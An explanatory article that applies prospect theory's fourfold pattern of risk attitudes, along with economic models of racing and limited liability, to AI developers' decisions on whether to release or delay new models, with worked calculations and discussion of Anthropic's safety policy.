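# The fourfold pattern of risk attitudes and release decisions at AI developers

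## The choice between releasing an AI model and delaying it

The fourfold pattern of risk attitudes is a regularity in how people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes it as part of cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. In this theory, whether people take a risk depends on whether they stand to gain or lose and on whether the chance is high or low. AI developers face a choice of this kind when they finish a new model and decide whether to release it or hold it back for more safety work.

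In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) compared the choice between releasing an AI model and delaying it with a choice in a taxi. A passenger is riding with two close family members when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström then considers Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5. The aim, a useful product for millions of customers, is again harmless. The possible harm, an AI system that takes control of the world from humans and perhaps kills everyone, is again vastly larger than the benefit.

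Häggström thinks the differences between the cases only add to Altman's duty of restraint. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI catastrophe, the stakes are eight billion lives instead of four, and the taxi driver at least asks the passengers. But the lack of a reliable probability could also weaken the case for restraint. The true figure might be far below 1%, and Häggström accepts that a risk of one in 10<sup>30</sup> would hardly be worth considering.

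In its simplest form, the developer's choice is between delay, which brings a sure loss, and release, which most likely brings no loss but carries a tail risk, meaning a small probability of a very large one. In practice, a developer can also release a model to only a few customers, and delay reduces the risk only if the safety work succeeds and no rival releases something equally dangerous in the meantime. The simple form also assumes that executives see delay as a loss. Whether they do depends on their reference point, the state from which they count gains and losses. Executives at a company that has promised a launch this quarter will see a delay as a loss, while those at a company that had planned nothing until next year may not.

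### What delay costs

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. The exercise covers continuing computing bills, obligations to customers, and the effects on cash, forecasts given to investors, and pay. The 90-day figure is a stress test, not a recommended waiting time.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can now roughly estimate some of these items. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45%, or about $5 billion, in three months. Holding back a new model does not stop sales of the old ones, so the revenue lost to a 90-day delay is probably closer to $5 billion than to $16.8 billion, at least as long as existing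 customers stay. Computing power is the larger commitment, at roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's count, and a developer that has reserved capacity for a launch generally has to pay for it even if the machines sit idle. But Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, so a one-quarter delay looks expensive but survivable.

The value of a lead over rivals is harder to estimate. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that customers disliked while a competing OpenAI model impressed them, so a few months can matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also treats the lead as a safety matter. The policy is the company's safety framework, its published rules for managing catastrophic risk when it develops and releases models. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the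 pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to bring its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but the February 2026 version dropped that commitment. The argument may well be right, but a company eager to release would also find it convenient, and a reader can't tell from the argument alone which is the case.

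Delaying a release can hurt staff, whose targets and pay can depend on the launch date, and users, who wait longer for a better product. Users' losses do not appear in the company's accounts, but Anthropic counts them in principle, since it promises to explain in its regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Shareholders also have an interest, and Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

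The possible loss from releasing a model has no obvious limit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also said that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

### Who decides

Under the Anthropic policy in force since July 2026, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

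The board of directors has a limited formal role, which begins after the two executives have approved the report. The executives then share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect most of the directors. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to dangers that other companies' systems pose anyway. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so even this approval may not concern a particular release, although a significantly more capable model does require its own published analysis. Presumably the board could step in at other times, because boards can normally overrule or replace a chief executive. Sharma notes that a board committee on safety and risk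 helps oversee the work, but asks how the company would settle a disagreement between management, board and Trust while a delay was costing it money. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the Trust if they vote together with employees.

OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, tied the release decision more closely to a test result. According to Häggström, it graded models from Low to Critical in four areas of danger, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The worst of the four grades became the model's overall grade, which determined what OpenAI's own rules allowed the company to do with the model, including whether it could release it.

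Anthropic has also written down when it will delay. If it has a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. The firm commitments therefore cover situations in which Anthropic would lose the least ground to rivals by delaying, or in which rivals bear similar burdens. In other cases, the executives decide, and a test of the fourfold pattern at Anthropic would largely examine how two people act on an assessment that others wrote.

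### Expected value and attitudes to risk

Suppose someone must either pay $10 or accept a 1% chance of losing $1,000. The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected loss is 1% of $1,000, or $10, the same as the sure payment. A risk-averse person pays the $10. A risk-neutral person has no preference, and a risk-seeking person takes the gamble.

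A choice reveals little about a person's attitude to risk unless the options have equal expected value. In the taxi example, if each of the four people has forty years left, the jump loses 1.6 years of life in expectation and saves twenty minutes, five for each person. A passenger who refuses may be risk averse, but a risk-neutral or even fairly risk-seeking passenger would refuse too.

Häggström applies the same kind of calculation to a model release. If GPT-5 had one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has named 2% as the highest extinction risk he would accept from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying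 such a figure to each model separately, because if every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be slightly under one half.

### The fourfold pattern

In *Your money and your life*, Oliver (2018) presents the pattern as a two-by-two table and tests it with lawsuits. An everyday example for each cell makes the pattern easier to remember.

| | Gains | Losses |
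| --- | --- | --- |
| **High probability** | Risk averse: a plaintiff with a strong case settles for less than the expected award | Risk seeking: a defendant with a weak case fights on in court instead of paying a settlement |
| **Low probability** | Risk seeking: someone buys a lottery ticket | Risk averse: a homeowner buys fire insurance |

Tversky and Kahneman found the fourfold pattern in a study of 25 graduate students, 22 of whom showed it in full. The median student valued a 1% chance of winning $400 at $12, three times its expected value of $4, but valued a 99% chance at only $377, below its expected value of $396. Risk attitudes reversed for losses. A 1% chance of losing $400 seemed as bad as losing $14 for certain, and a 99% chance seemed as bad as losing $380, which is less than the expected loss of $396. Oliver points out that later experimenters have had mixed results.

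Releasing an AI model carries a small chance of a large loss, and the fourfold pattern predicts risk aversion for such losses. Executives who fit the pattern would accept a cost of delay somewhat above the expected loss from release, much as homeowners pay fire insurance premiums above their expected losses from fire.

Tversky and Kahneman report risk seeking when people choose between a sure loss and a "substantial probability" of a larger one, as a defendant does when he will almost certainly lose in court. A developer with a 1% chance of catastrophe is not in that position, so it is a mistake to claim, as is sometimes done, that prospect theory explains a rushed release because people gamble on an unlikely disaster to escape a sure loss. The mistake probably comes from the shorter slogan that people are risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses, which leaves out probability.

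The correct version also has limits that bear directly on AI. Tversky and Kahneman predict risk aversion for unlikely losses provided that the outcomes are not extreme, so their prediction may not apply to human extinction. They also caution that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. An executive who neglects the chance of catastrophe sees only the disadvantages of delay and releases the model.

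### Attitude, belief and incentive

If a developer releases a model that outsiders consider dangerous, its executives' attitude to risk is one of three possible explanations. To distinguish between them, suppose that delay would cost $1 billion and that release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss from release is then also $1 billion.

An executive may prefer release because of their attitude to risk, their beliefs or the company's incentives. One who accepts these numbers, expects the company to bear the whole loss, and still prefers to release is risk seeking. Another may put the chance of disaster at one in 100,000, which reduces the expected loss to $10 million and makes release look like the better option even to someone risk neutral. A third may agree with every number but know that the company can lose at most $100 billion before it is bankrupt,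 with the rest of the damage falling on other people. The company's own expected loss is then $100 million, a tenth of the cost of delay, so it has an incentive to release even if the executive is not risk seeking.

Häggström argues that the heads of the leading companies are not pressing on because they are unaware of the danger, since they have talked about it in public for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan also reports. This rules out ignorance, but their beliefs could still explain why they press on, because Amodei's figure concerns AI as a whole, and someone can hold it while thinking that the next model is almost certainly safe.

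Häggström instead proposes four motives: the thought that someone else will build the technology anyway, the conviction that humanity is better off if one's own company gets there first, a "we can handle it" culture, and short-term commercial pressure. The first two are beliefs about what delay would achieve, and competition gives companies a reason to hold them. The "we can handle it" culture involves a belief about the size of the risk, and commercial pressure is an incentive. None of the four requires an executive to prefer a gamble to a sure loss of equal expected value.

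## What cumulative prospect theory predicts for a release decision

The fourfold pattern shows whether a person tends to seek or avoid risk, but it shows little about how strongly. Predicting a release decision also requires knowing how large a possible catastrophe must be, compared with the loss from delay, before a typical person chooses to delay. In cumulative prospect theory, two functions determine this threshold. The value function converts each gain or loss into a measure of how good or bad it feels, and the weighting function converts each probability into a decision weight, which is how much the probability influences the choice. Tversky and Kahneman fitted both functions to the choices of each of their 25 students and reported the median results, which most later calculations use.

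### The value of a loss

With the median estimates, a loss of size L has the value

v(−L) = −2.25 × L<sup>0.88</sup>

A gain of size G has the value G<sup>0.88</sup>, without the 2.25. That number measures loss aversion, and it means that a loss feels 2.25 times as bad as a gain of the same size feels good. The students' answers about coin tosses suggest a similar figure. When they could lose $100 on a toss, the median student needed a possible win of $202 to find the bet just acceptable.

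The exponent of 0.88 describes diminishing sensitivity, meaning each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before. A loss ten times as large feels only 7.6 times as bad, and one a thousand times as large about 437 times as bad. On its own, this would make people prefer a gamble to a sure loss of equal expected value, because the pain of a loss grows more slowly than its size.

### The weight of a probability

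The weighting function for losses is

w(p) = p<sup>0.69</sup> / (p<sup>0.69</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>0.69</sup>)<sup>1/0.69</sup>

The parameter of 0.69 sets how much the curve bends. If it were 1, every decision weight would equal its probability. At 0.69, the weights are higher than the probabilities when those are small and lower when they are large. For a probability of 1%, the numerator is 0.0417 and the denominator is 1.0508, so the weight is about 0.040, four times the probability. A probability of 0.1% gets a weight of about 0.0084, more than eight times the probability, while a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.454.

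Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), the original version of the theory, distinguishes overweighting a rare event from overestimating its probability, which is a common error. An executive who gives a 1% chance of catastrophe a decision weight of 0.04 may know that the chance is 1%. Overweighting is therefore an attitude to risk, not a belief about how likely the event is, and an executive who also overestimates the danger has a second reason to delay.

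### The break-even loss

Suppose that delay costs a developer C for certain and removes the danger, while release carries a probability p of losing L and otherwise costs nothing. The theory predicts delay if

w(p) × L<sup>0.88</sup> > C<sup>0.88</sup>

or, after rearranging, if L is more than (1/w(p))<sup>1/0.88</sup> times C. The 2.25 is on both sides and cancels out, so loss aversion has no effect on a choice in which every outcome is a loss or zero.

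| Chance of the large loss | Decision weight | Typical person delays if the loss exceeds the delay cost by a factor of | Risk-neutral person delays above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.0084 | 228 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 39 | 100 |
| 10% | 0.170 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.454 | 2.45 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.775 | 1.34 | 1.11 |

At a 1% chance of disaster, the typical person delays once the possible loss from release reaches about 39 times the loss from delay, while a risk-neutral person would release until it reached 100 times. The typical person would therefore accept a loss from delay of up to 2.6 times the expected loss from release. At a 0.1% chance, that limit rises to 4.4 times, so the predicted caution grows relative to the expected loss as disaster becomes less likely.

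The weighting function and the value function have opposite effects on the prediction. The weighting function alone would give a break-even factor of about 25 at 1% (1 divided by 0.0397). Diminishing sensitivity makes the catastrophe feel less bad in proportion to its size, which raises the factor to 39. It also lowers the probability at which the prediction turns from risk aversion to risk seeking, from about 38%, where decision weights fall below probabilities, to 24.5%. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that overweighting is necessary but not sufficient for risk aversion towards losses.

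The factor of 39 comes from a smooth curve, and the students' actual answers give factors both above and below it. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to losing $3 for certain, which gives a factor of 67. The $14 already mentioned for a 1% chance of losing $400 gives a factor of 29. Individual students also differed, and three of the 25 took the gamble in 60% to 80% of their choices about unlikely losses. At a company like Anthropic, where two executives make the final decision, the median is weak evidence of whether one of them is an exception.

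In the earlier example of the three executives, delay cost $1 billion and release carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion loss. A risk-neutral executive would be indifferent, but one with typical attitudes would delay, because the loss is 1,000 times the cost of delay and the break-even factor is only 228. The same executive, though averse to unlikely losses, would release the model given a different belief or incentive. If they put the chance at one in 100,000, the break-even factor would be about 8,300 and the theory would predict release. It would also predict release if the chance stayed at one in a thousand but the company could lose no more than $100 billion, which is only 100 times the cost of delay.

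### Delay that only reduces the danger

Safety work may leave some of the risk in place. If a delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the probability halves, but the decision weight falls by only 37%, from 0.040 to 0.025. The break-even factor rises from 39 to about 120, while for a risk-neutral person it doubles from 100 to 200. The typical person is still more cautious than the risk-neutral person, but by a smaller margin.

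Kahneman and Tversky's theory similarly implies that people who are just willing to pay for full insurance will reject a policy that costs half as much and halves the probability of an uninsured loss. They illustrate the intuition with the economist Richard Zeckhauser's example of someone who is forced to play Russian roulette but may first pay to remove one bullet. Most people feel they would pay far more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although either change lowers the probability of death by one sixth.

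Cumulative prospect theory predicts that a safety team could obtain a delay more easily by promising to eliminate a danger than by offering an equal reduction in a danger that would remain. Eliminating a 1% risk removes 0.040 of decision weight, while cutting a 2% risk to 1% removes only 0.023. Nobody can promise to eliminate every catastrophic risk from a highly capable model, so the simple break-even figures probably overstate how much caution the theory predicts in practice. How executives describe the work could also matter, because a fix for one known flaw can look like complete protection if nobody mentions the others.

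### A release with three outcomes

Real releases can also go wrong in small, likely ways. For example, a developer might know of a fault in a model that it could fix by delaying the release, at a sure cost of $100 million. Releasing the model now would carry an 84% chance of $120 million in refunds and repairs, a 15% chance that nobody runs into the fault, and a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $10 billion.

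With several possible losses, cumulative prospect theory assigns weights in order, starting from the worst loss. The disaster gets the weight of a 1% chance, 0.0397. The chance of losing at least 12 is 85%, which has a weight of 0.7173, so the loss of 12 gets 0.7173 − 0.0397 = 0.6776. *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights* (Tversky and Wakker, 1995) sets out this rule for any number of outcomes.

The 1979 version weighted each probability separately, which caused problems when there were many outcomes. Under separate weighting with the 1992 curve, dividing the 1% disaster into ten slightly different disasters, each with a probability of 0.1%, would raise the total weight from 0.040 to 0.084. The theory could then predict that a person would choose a plainly worse option. Under the cumulative rule, the total weight stays at 0.040.

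The table multiplies each decision weight by the loss raised to the power 0.88 and leaves out the factor of 2.25, which is the same for every loss. The last column caps the worst loss at 30, as could happen if the company went bankrupt before paying for all the damage.

| Result of release | Probability | Decision weight | Contribution, worst loss 1,000 | Contribution, worst loss 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
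| Disaster | 1% | 0.0397 | 17.317 | 0.791 |
| Loss of 12 | 84% | 0.6776 | 6.035 | 6.035 |
| No loss | 15% | 0.2827 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 1 | 23.352 | 6.826 |

The sure loss of 10 from delay comes to 7.586 on the same scale. Reversing the exponent shows that, without the cap, release feels as bad as a sure loss of about 36, so the theory predicts delay. A risk-neutral person would also delay, since the expected loss from release is 20.08 (10.08 from the repairs plus 10 from the disaster).

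With the cap, release feels as bad as a sure loss of 8.9, which is less than 10, so the theory now predicts release. A risk-neutral person would still delay, because the expected loss is 10.08 plus 0.30, or 10.38. The theory's prediction switches to release when the cap falls below about 64. A risk-neutral person would delay under any cap, because the expected loss from the likely repairs alone is above 10.

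In the capped case, the typical person is risk seeking. Because the disaster costs the company at most 30, it contributes little to the calculation, and the choice is mostly between losing 10 for certain and very probably losing 12. People tend to gamble on likely losses of that kind. Somebody who saw only the decision might wrongly conclude that the company had gambled on a catastrophe to escape a sure loss, but people would still turn this gamble down if the company faced the full cost of the disaster.

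The cap could have a weaker effect than this if reaching it ended the company. Kahneman and Tversky expected aversion to rise sharply near a loss that forces a change in someone's way of life, such as selling the family home, and bankruptcy may affect executives similarly. For the theory to predict delay again, a loss of 30 that ended the company would have to feel as bad to them as an ordinary loss of about 64. That seems plausible for founders who have spent years building the company, but it may not be for managers who could easily find another job.

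### A developer that is behind

All these calculations assume a reference point from which delay is a loss. For executives who had planned to launch next year, launching now would be a gain. The choice then mixes gains with losses, so loss aversion no longer cancels out. The weighting function for gains has the same form, with a parameter of 0.61. With a 1% chance of disaster, the typical person delays once the possible loss, measured from the position after a successful launch, is about 15 times the benefit of launching early. The factor was 39 when delay counted as a loss. A risk-neutral person's factor is 100 in both cases, because the money at stake is the same.

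Falling behind can make a developer less cautious by changing what it counts as a loss. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often measure outcomes against what they expected or hoped for rather than what they have. An entrepreneur who gets through a slump better than competitors may even see a small loss as a gain. Similarly, an AI developer that measures itself against the leading company will tend to see any distance from the leader as a loss. Suppose that, for each of two developers, launching now is worth 10 more than delaying but carries a 1% chance of losing 200. The first is content with its position and sees the 10 as a gain, so the theory predicts that it will delay. The second needs the launch to catch up with a rival and sees delay as a loss of 10, so the theory predicts that it will release.

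But the second developer isn't risk seeking, because a risk-neutral developer would also release. The expected loss from the disaster is 2, and the loss from delay is 10. At a probability of 1%, being behind only makes the predicted choice less risk averse. The effect is smaller if the gap is too wide for one launch to close. If a successful launch would leave the developer 50 short of its target and delay would leave it 60 short, the break-even factor falls from 39 to about 29, because another 10 hurts less after a shortfall of 50 than the first 10 did. That is still well above the 15 for a developer that sees an early launch as a gain. In this version of the theory, the pressure to release is greatest for a developer that could catch up with a single launch.

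Kahneman and Tversky argued that people who have "not made peace" with their losses accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. In their example, a person who has lost 2,000 can either get back 1,000 for certain or take an even chance of getting back 2,000 or nothing. Someone who still measures outcomes from their position before the loss sees this as a choice between losing 1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 2,000, and most people prefer the gamble. A 50% chance is well above the one-in-four level at which risk seeking begins, so the argument applies to a developer that will probably fail whatever it does, but much less to one that faces a small chance of catastrophe.

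*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, reports that players who were behind kept choosing unsafe development, while those ahead tended to choose it less. The study attributes this pattern partly to players' responses to their opponents, which cumulative prospect theory leaves out because it models one person's choices.

The way options are described can also change the reference point. According to Kahneman and Tversky, perhaps the most effective way to stop people taking risks to avoid losses is to describe each option by the total wealth it would leave them with. A board that asks what a 90-day delay would cost, as Sharma recommends, frames the delay as a loss. The board could instead compare the company's total value after a delay with its possible values after a release, including its value after a disaster. The figures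 would contain the same information, but the theory predicts more caution from a board that compares totals.

### Extremely small probabilities

The theory is weakest at the probabilities that matter most for catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman considered their weighting function a good approximation between 5% and 95%, a range that excludes even the 1% in the main example. In their 1979 paper, they had already cautioned that people may overweight or neglect a very small probability, and they suggested a mechanism for each response. If people give an event any weight at all, there may be a minimum weight they can give it, which would produce overweighting. People also simplify a problem before they evaluate it, and may discard a very unlikely outcome in the process.

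In one of Kahneman and Tversky's own questions, 83% of 72 people gave the first response, choosing to lose 5 for certain over a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. The possible loss was 1,000 times the sure one, so the two options had equal expected value. The 1992 estimates also predict this choice, because 1,000 is well above 228. The other 17% may have been risk seeking, or they may have treated 0.1% as zero. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged evidence from surveys and experiments that people sometimes ignore small probabilities of disaster, and that small changes in how a problem is worded can greatly affect whether they insure.

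The theory does not predict whether an executive will overweight a remote catastrophe or ignore it. That could depend on something as simple as whether the catastrophe has its own page in the report the executive reads before deciding.

Even among people who do overweight tiny probabilities, the amount depends heavily on the formula. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived an alternative from a set of consistency conditions on choices:

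w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)<sup>α</sup>)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the curve bends. For every α, the curve crosses the line where weight equals probability at a probability of 1/e, or about 37%. Prelec used an α of 0.65 to illustrate how the curve behaves at very small probabilities. At a probability of 50%, this curve gives a weight of 0.455 and Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives 0.454, so researchers could hardly distinguish the two from choices about even chances.

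The curves separate quickly as the probability falls. With the same value function, replacing Tversky and Kahneman's formula with Prelec's lowers the break-even factor from 39 to 21 at a probability of 1%, and from 228 to 54 at 0.1%. At one in a million, the factor is about 51,000 under Tversky and Kahneman's formula, about 525 under Prelec's, and a million under expected value. At that probability, a developer whose possible loss is 10,000 times its cost of delay would wait under Prelec's formula and release under the other two. Under all three, a large enough loss should lead to delay.

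Prelec's curve also becomes less sensitive to proportional changes in probability near zero, so two chances in a million feel much like one. A safety team that halved such a risk would get little credit for it.

Some results depend less on the choice of formula. With Prelec's curve, risk aversion changes to risk seeking at about 24%, close to the earlier 24.5%. In the example with three outcomes, the curve still predicts delay without the cap and release with it, although the margin for release is smaller. The capped release feels as bad as a sure loss of 9.6, compared with 10 for delay.

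The value function is just as uncertain for extreme losses. The median exponent of 0.88 comes from students who considered losses of at most $400. Kahneman and Tversky expected the main features of their value function to apply to lives as well as money, but they allowed that sensitivity might stop diminishing for intolerably large losses. If executives saw human extinction as such a loss, they would delay at even lower probabilities than the formulas suggest.

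### Unknown probabilities

So far we have assumed that the executive knows the probability of catastrophe, but nobody can calculate it as they could for a roulette wheel. Economists call a choice ambiguous when its probabilities are unknown. A person is ambiguity averse if they prefer a known risk to an unknown one that seems equally likely. In Daniel Ellsberg's standard example, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on.

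Kahneman and Tversky concluded from this work that vagueness reduces decision weights. A lower weight makes a bet on a possible gain less attractive, but it would make release more likely when the risk is a catastrophe, because a vague danger would count for less than a precise one.

Later experiments with unlikely losses mostly contradict this. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) used the movements of stock indices as a natural source of uncertainty and found a fourfold pattern for ambiguity as well. People were averse to ambiguity when losses were unlikely and sought it when losses were likely. If executives shared that pattern, uncertainty about the probability of an unlikely catastrophe would give them another reason to delay.

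The pattern may hold for only a minority of people. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, gave 73 participants a choice between two bags of coloured chips. The first bag carried a 10% chance of losing €20. The second contained up to ten colours in unknown proportions, and participants lost €20 if they drew a colour they had picked in advance. Most participants (63%) chose the unknown bag, but a finer measurement showed that about two thirds were close to neutral. Among the 25 who were clearly not neutral, 72% preferred the known risk, as the fourfold pattern predicts. Not knowing the probability therefore made little difference to most people in this experiment, although 10% is much higher than the probabilities at issue for AI.

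Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes*, studied much rarer events with more money. They gave 50 students €300 each in cash, which a student could lose if a ticket with a particular number was drawn from a bag. The tickets had numbers from 1 to 200, but the students didn't know how many tickets there were or which numbers they had. For each event, they measured the matching probability, which is the known chance of losing €300 that a student considered as bad as the unknown one.

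The measure works even though nobody can say what the right probability would have been. If students neither overweighted nor neglected rare events, the matching probability for one number plus that for three others should equal the matching probability for all four together. Instead, the separate figures added up to more than the combined one, by a median of 0.75 percentage points. That is a large discrepancy, since someone who thought every number equally likely would have put the chance of all four together at 2%. In a parallel group that could win €300, the difference was only 0.15 points. About a third of all the students were close to neutral. The experimenters found no group that neglected rare events, although students can't easily overlook events when an experimenter asks about them one after another.

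If executives behave the same way, how they list the dangers could affect the decision. A company that evaluates cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control separately might give them more total weight than one that considers "catastrophe" as a single item, even if both believe the overall probability is the same.

Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu describe three ways to interpret the overweighting. One is that people may simply dislike ambiguity about unlikely losses and like it about likely ones. Another is that people may struggle to tell likelihoods apart when the probabilities are unknown, so they treat a rare event and a fairly common one too much alike. In that case, a developer's executives would respond weakly to new evidence. A test result that cut the estimated danger by a factor of ten might barely change how they felt about the release.

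In the third interpretation, a person considers a range of probabilities and evaluates an option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. An executive who finds every probability between one in 100,000 and 2% credible, and who gives the two ends equal weight, will act as though the probability were about 1%, even if most of the company's experts favour a figure near the bottom. The decision would depend largely on the highest estimate the executive still takes seriously, so ruling out the highest estimates could do more to bring about a release than lowering the experts' average.

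The source of the uncertainty can matter as much as its amount. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in which people often preferred a bet on an event in their own area of competence to a matched bet on a chance device, even though only the chance device had a clear probability. Executives at AI developers know a great deal about their own models, so they may be more comfortable than an outsider with a vague risk from a release, even if both estimate the same probability.

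## Economic models of racing, shared losses and limited liability

A developer can accept a tail risk without distorting any probabilities. In most economic models of AI races, companies are risk neutral and weigh every probability correctly, yet they often proceed when they would all do better by waiting. The models therefore show how much risk companies may take because of incentives alone, without the fourfold pattern.

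### A shared loss and a prize

Suppose that three AI companies are worth $300 billion each and that one of them has a new model ready. Delay costs that company $1 billion and makes the model safe. Release carries a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all three companies. The company's expected loss from release is 0.2% of $300 billion, or $600 million, which is less than the cost of delay, so a risk-neutral company releases the model. But the three companies together stand to lose $900 billion, an expected loss of $1.8 billion, so a common owner would delay. The $1.2 billion expected loss to the two rivals is a hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk added by one developer that falls on others. Harm to the public would make it much larger.

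A prize for arriving first adds to the pressure to release. Suppose the market leader will gain another $200 billion, and delay lowers this company's chance of leading by one percentage point. That raises the expected cost of delay by $2 billion, to $3 billion, so the company would release the model even if it had to count its rivals' losses as its own. A common owner of all three companies would still delay, because one of them gets the prize either way.

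Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) credits that paper with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that each developer in the 2016 model decides once and for all. Some later models let companies react to each other over time.

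*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make AI companies invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, since safety is hard to separate from product quality. For example, customers who keep getting wrong answers can switch to another company's model. The paper also argues that companies neglect catastrophic risks. One reason may be that a catastrophe would leave customers no chance to switch.

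### Limited liability and pay

Liability law could remove the hazard externality by making a company pay for the harm it does to others. Limited liability, which caps what a firm or person has to pay, can prevent this. If the catastrophe in the example did $10 trillion of damage to the public, the expected harm from release would be about $20 billion. But making the company liable for all the damage would not change its decision, because the catastrophe would already have cost it everything it has. Liability has more influence over accidents that a company would survive.

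Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, calculate how large a company's liability should be. In their model, a safe AI system earns the company a profit of 1 and gives consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe system does harm of D, of which the company pays L. If p is the chance that the system is unsafe, a company considering a single release goes ahead when

(1 − p) × 1 > p × L

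and the release benefits society when

(1 − p) × (1 + C) > p × D

The two conditions agree when L = D/(1 + C). Suppose consumers gain four times as much as the company and an unsafe system does harm of 1,000. The right liability is then 200, and the company releases only if the risk is below about 0.5%. If bankruptcy limits the company's payment to 50, it accepts risks of up to about 2%. But if it had to pay the full 1,000, it would not release the system at any risk above 0.1%, because it would bear all the harm and receive only a fifth of the benefit.

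Pay can also cap executives' own losses. Shares can't fall below zero, so executives who hold them lose nothing more once the company is bankrupt. Stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed exercise price, protect executives even more, because they don't have to use the options when the shares are worth less than that price.

Suppose the company will be worth $300 billion if it delays. If it releases the model, it has a 99% chance of being worth $302 billion and a 1% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value after release is about $299 billion, so risk-neutral shareholders prefer delay. Now suppose an executive has options on 1% of the company that will soon expire, with an exercise price that values the company at $300 billion. The executive gets nothing from delay but has a 99% chance of making $20 million from release, and would prefer release even if disaster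 were far more likely.

If the options' exercise price values the company at less than about $102 billion, the executive has so much to lose that delay becomes the better choice, as it is for shareholders. Founders and early employees may therefore have less reason to gamble than a manager who has just received new options. Pay of any kind matters little to an executive who expects to die in the catastrophe.

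### How fast three labs would race

Gan quantifies the hazard externality and the prize in a model of three AI labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Faster progress leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

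If the three labs race, each puts half of its computing power into capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that sets the same share for all three and maximises their joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

To explain the difference, Gan measures the value of a month of delay by how much it reduces cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. At racing speed, one more month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083 (8.3% in Gan's notation), which would raise the chance of survival from 25% to about 27%.

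When one lab delays for a month alone, the industry's danger falls by only a third as much as when all three labs delay. The lab also loses 0.25% of its payoff because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. A third of the full reduction in danger must therefore be worth at least 2.75% of its payoff for the lab to accept the delay, so the full reduction must be worth about 8.3%. The lab doesn't count the safety gains to its two rivals. Under a common rule, all three labs delay together, so they get the full reduction and their odds don't change. They accept the delay whenever that reduction is worth at least 0.25% of their payoff.

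The table shows what happens when Gan removes the prize, the hazard externality or both.

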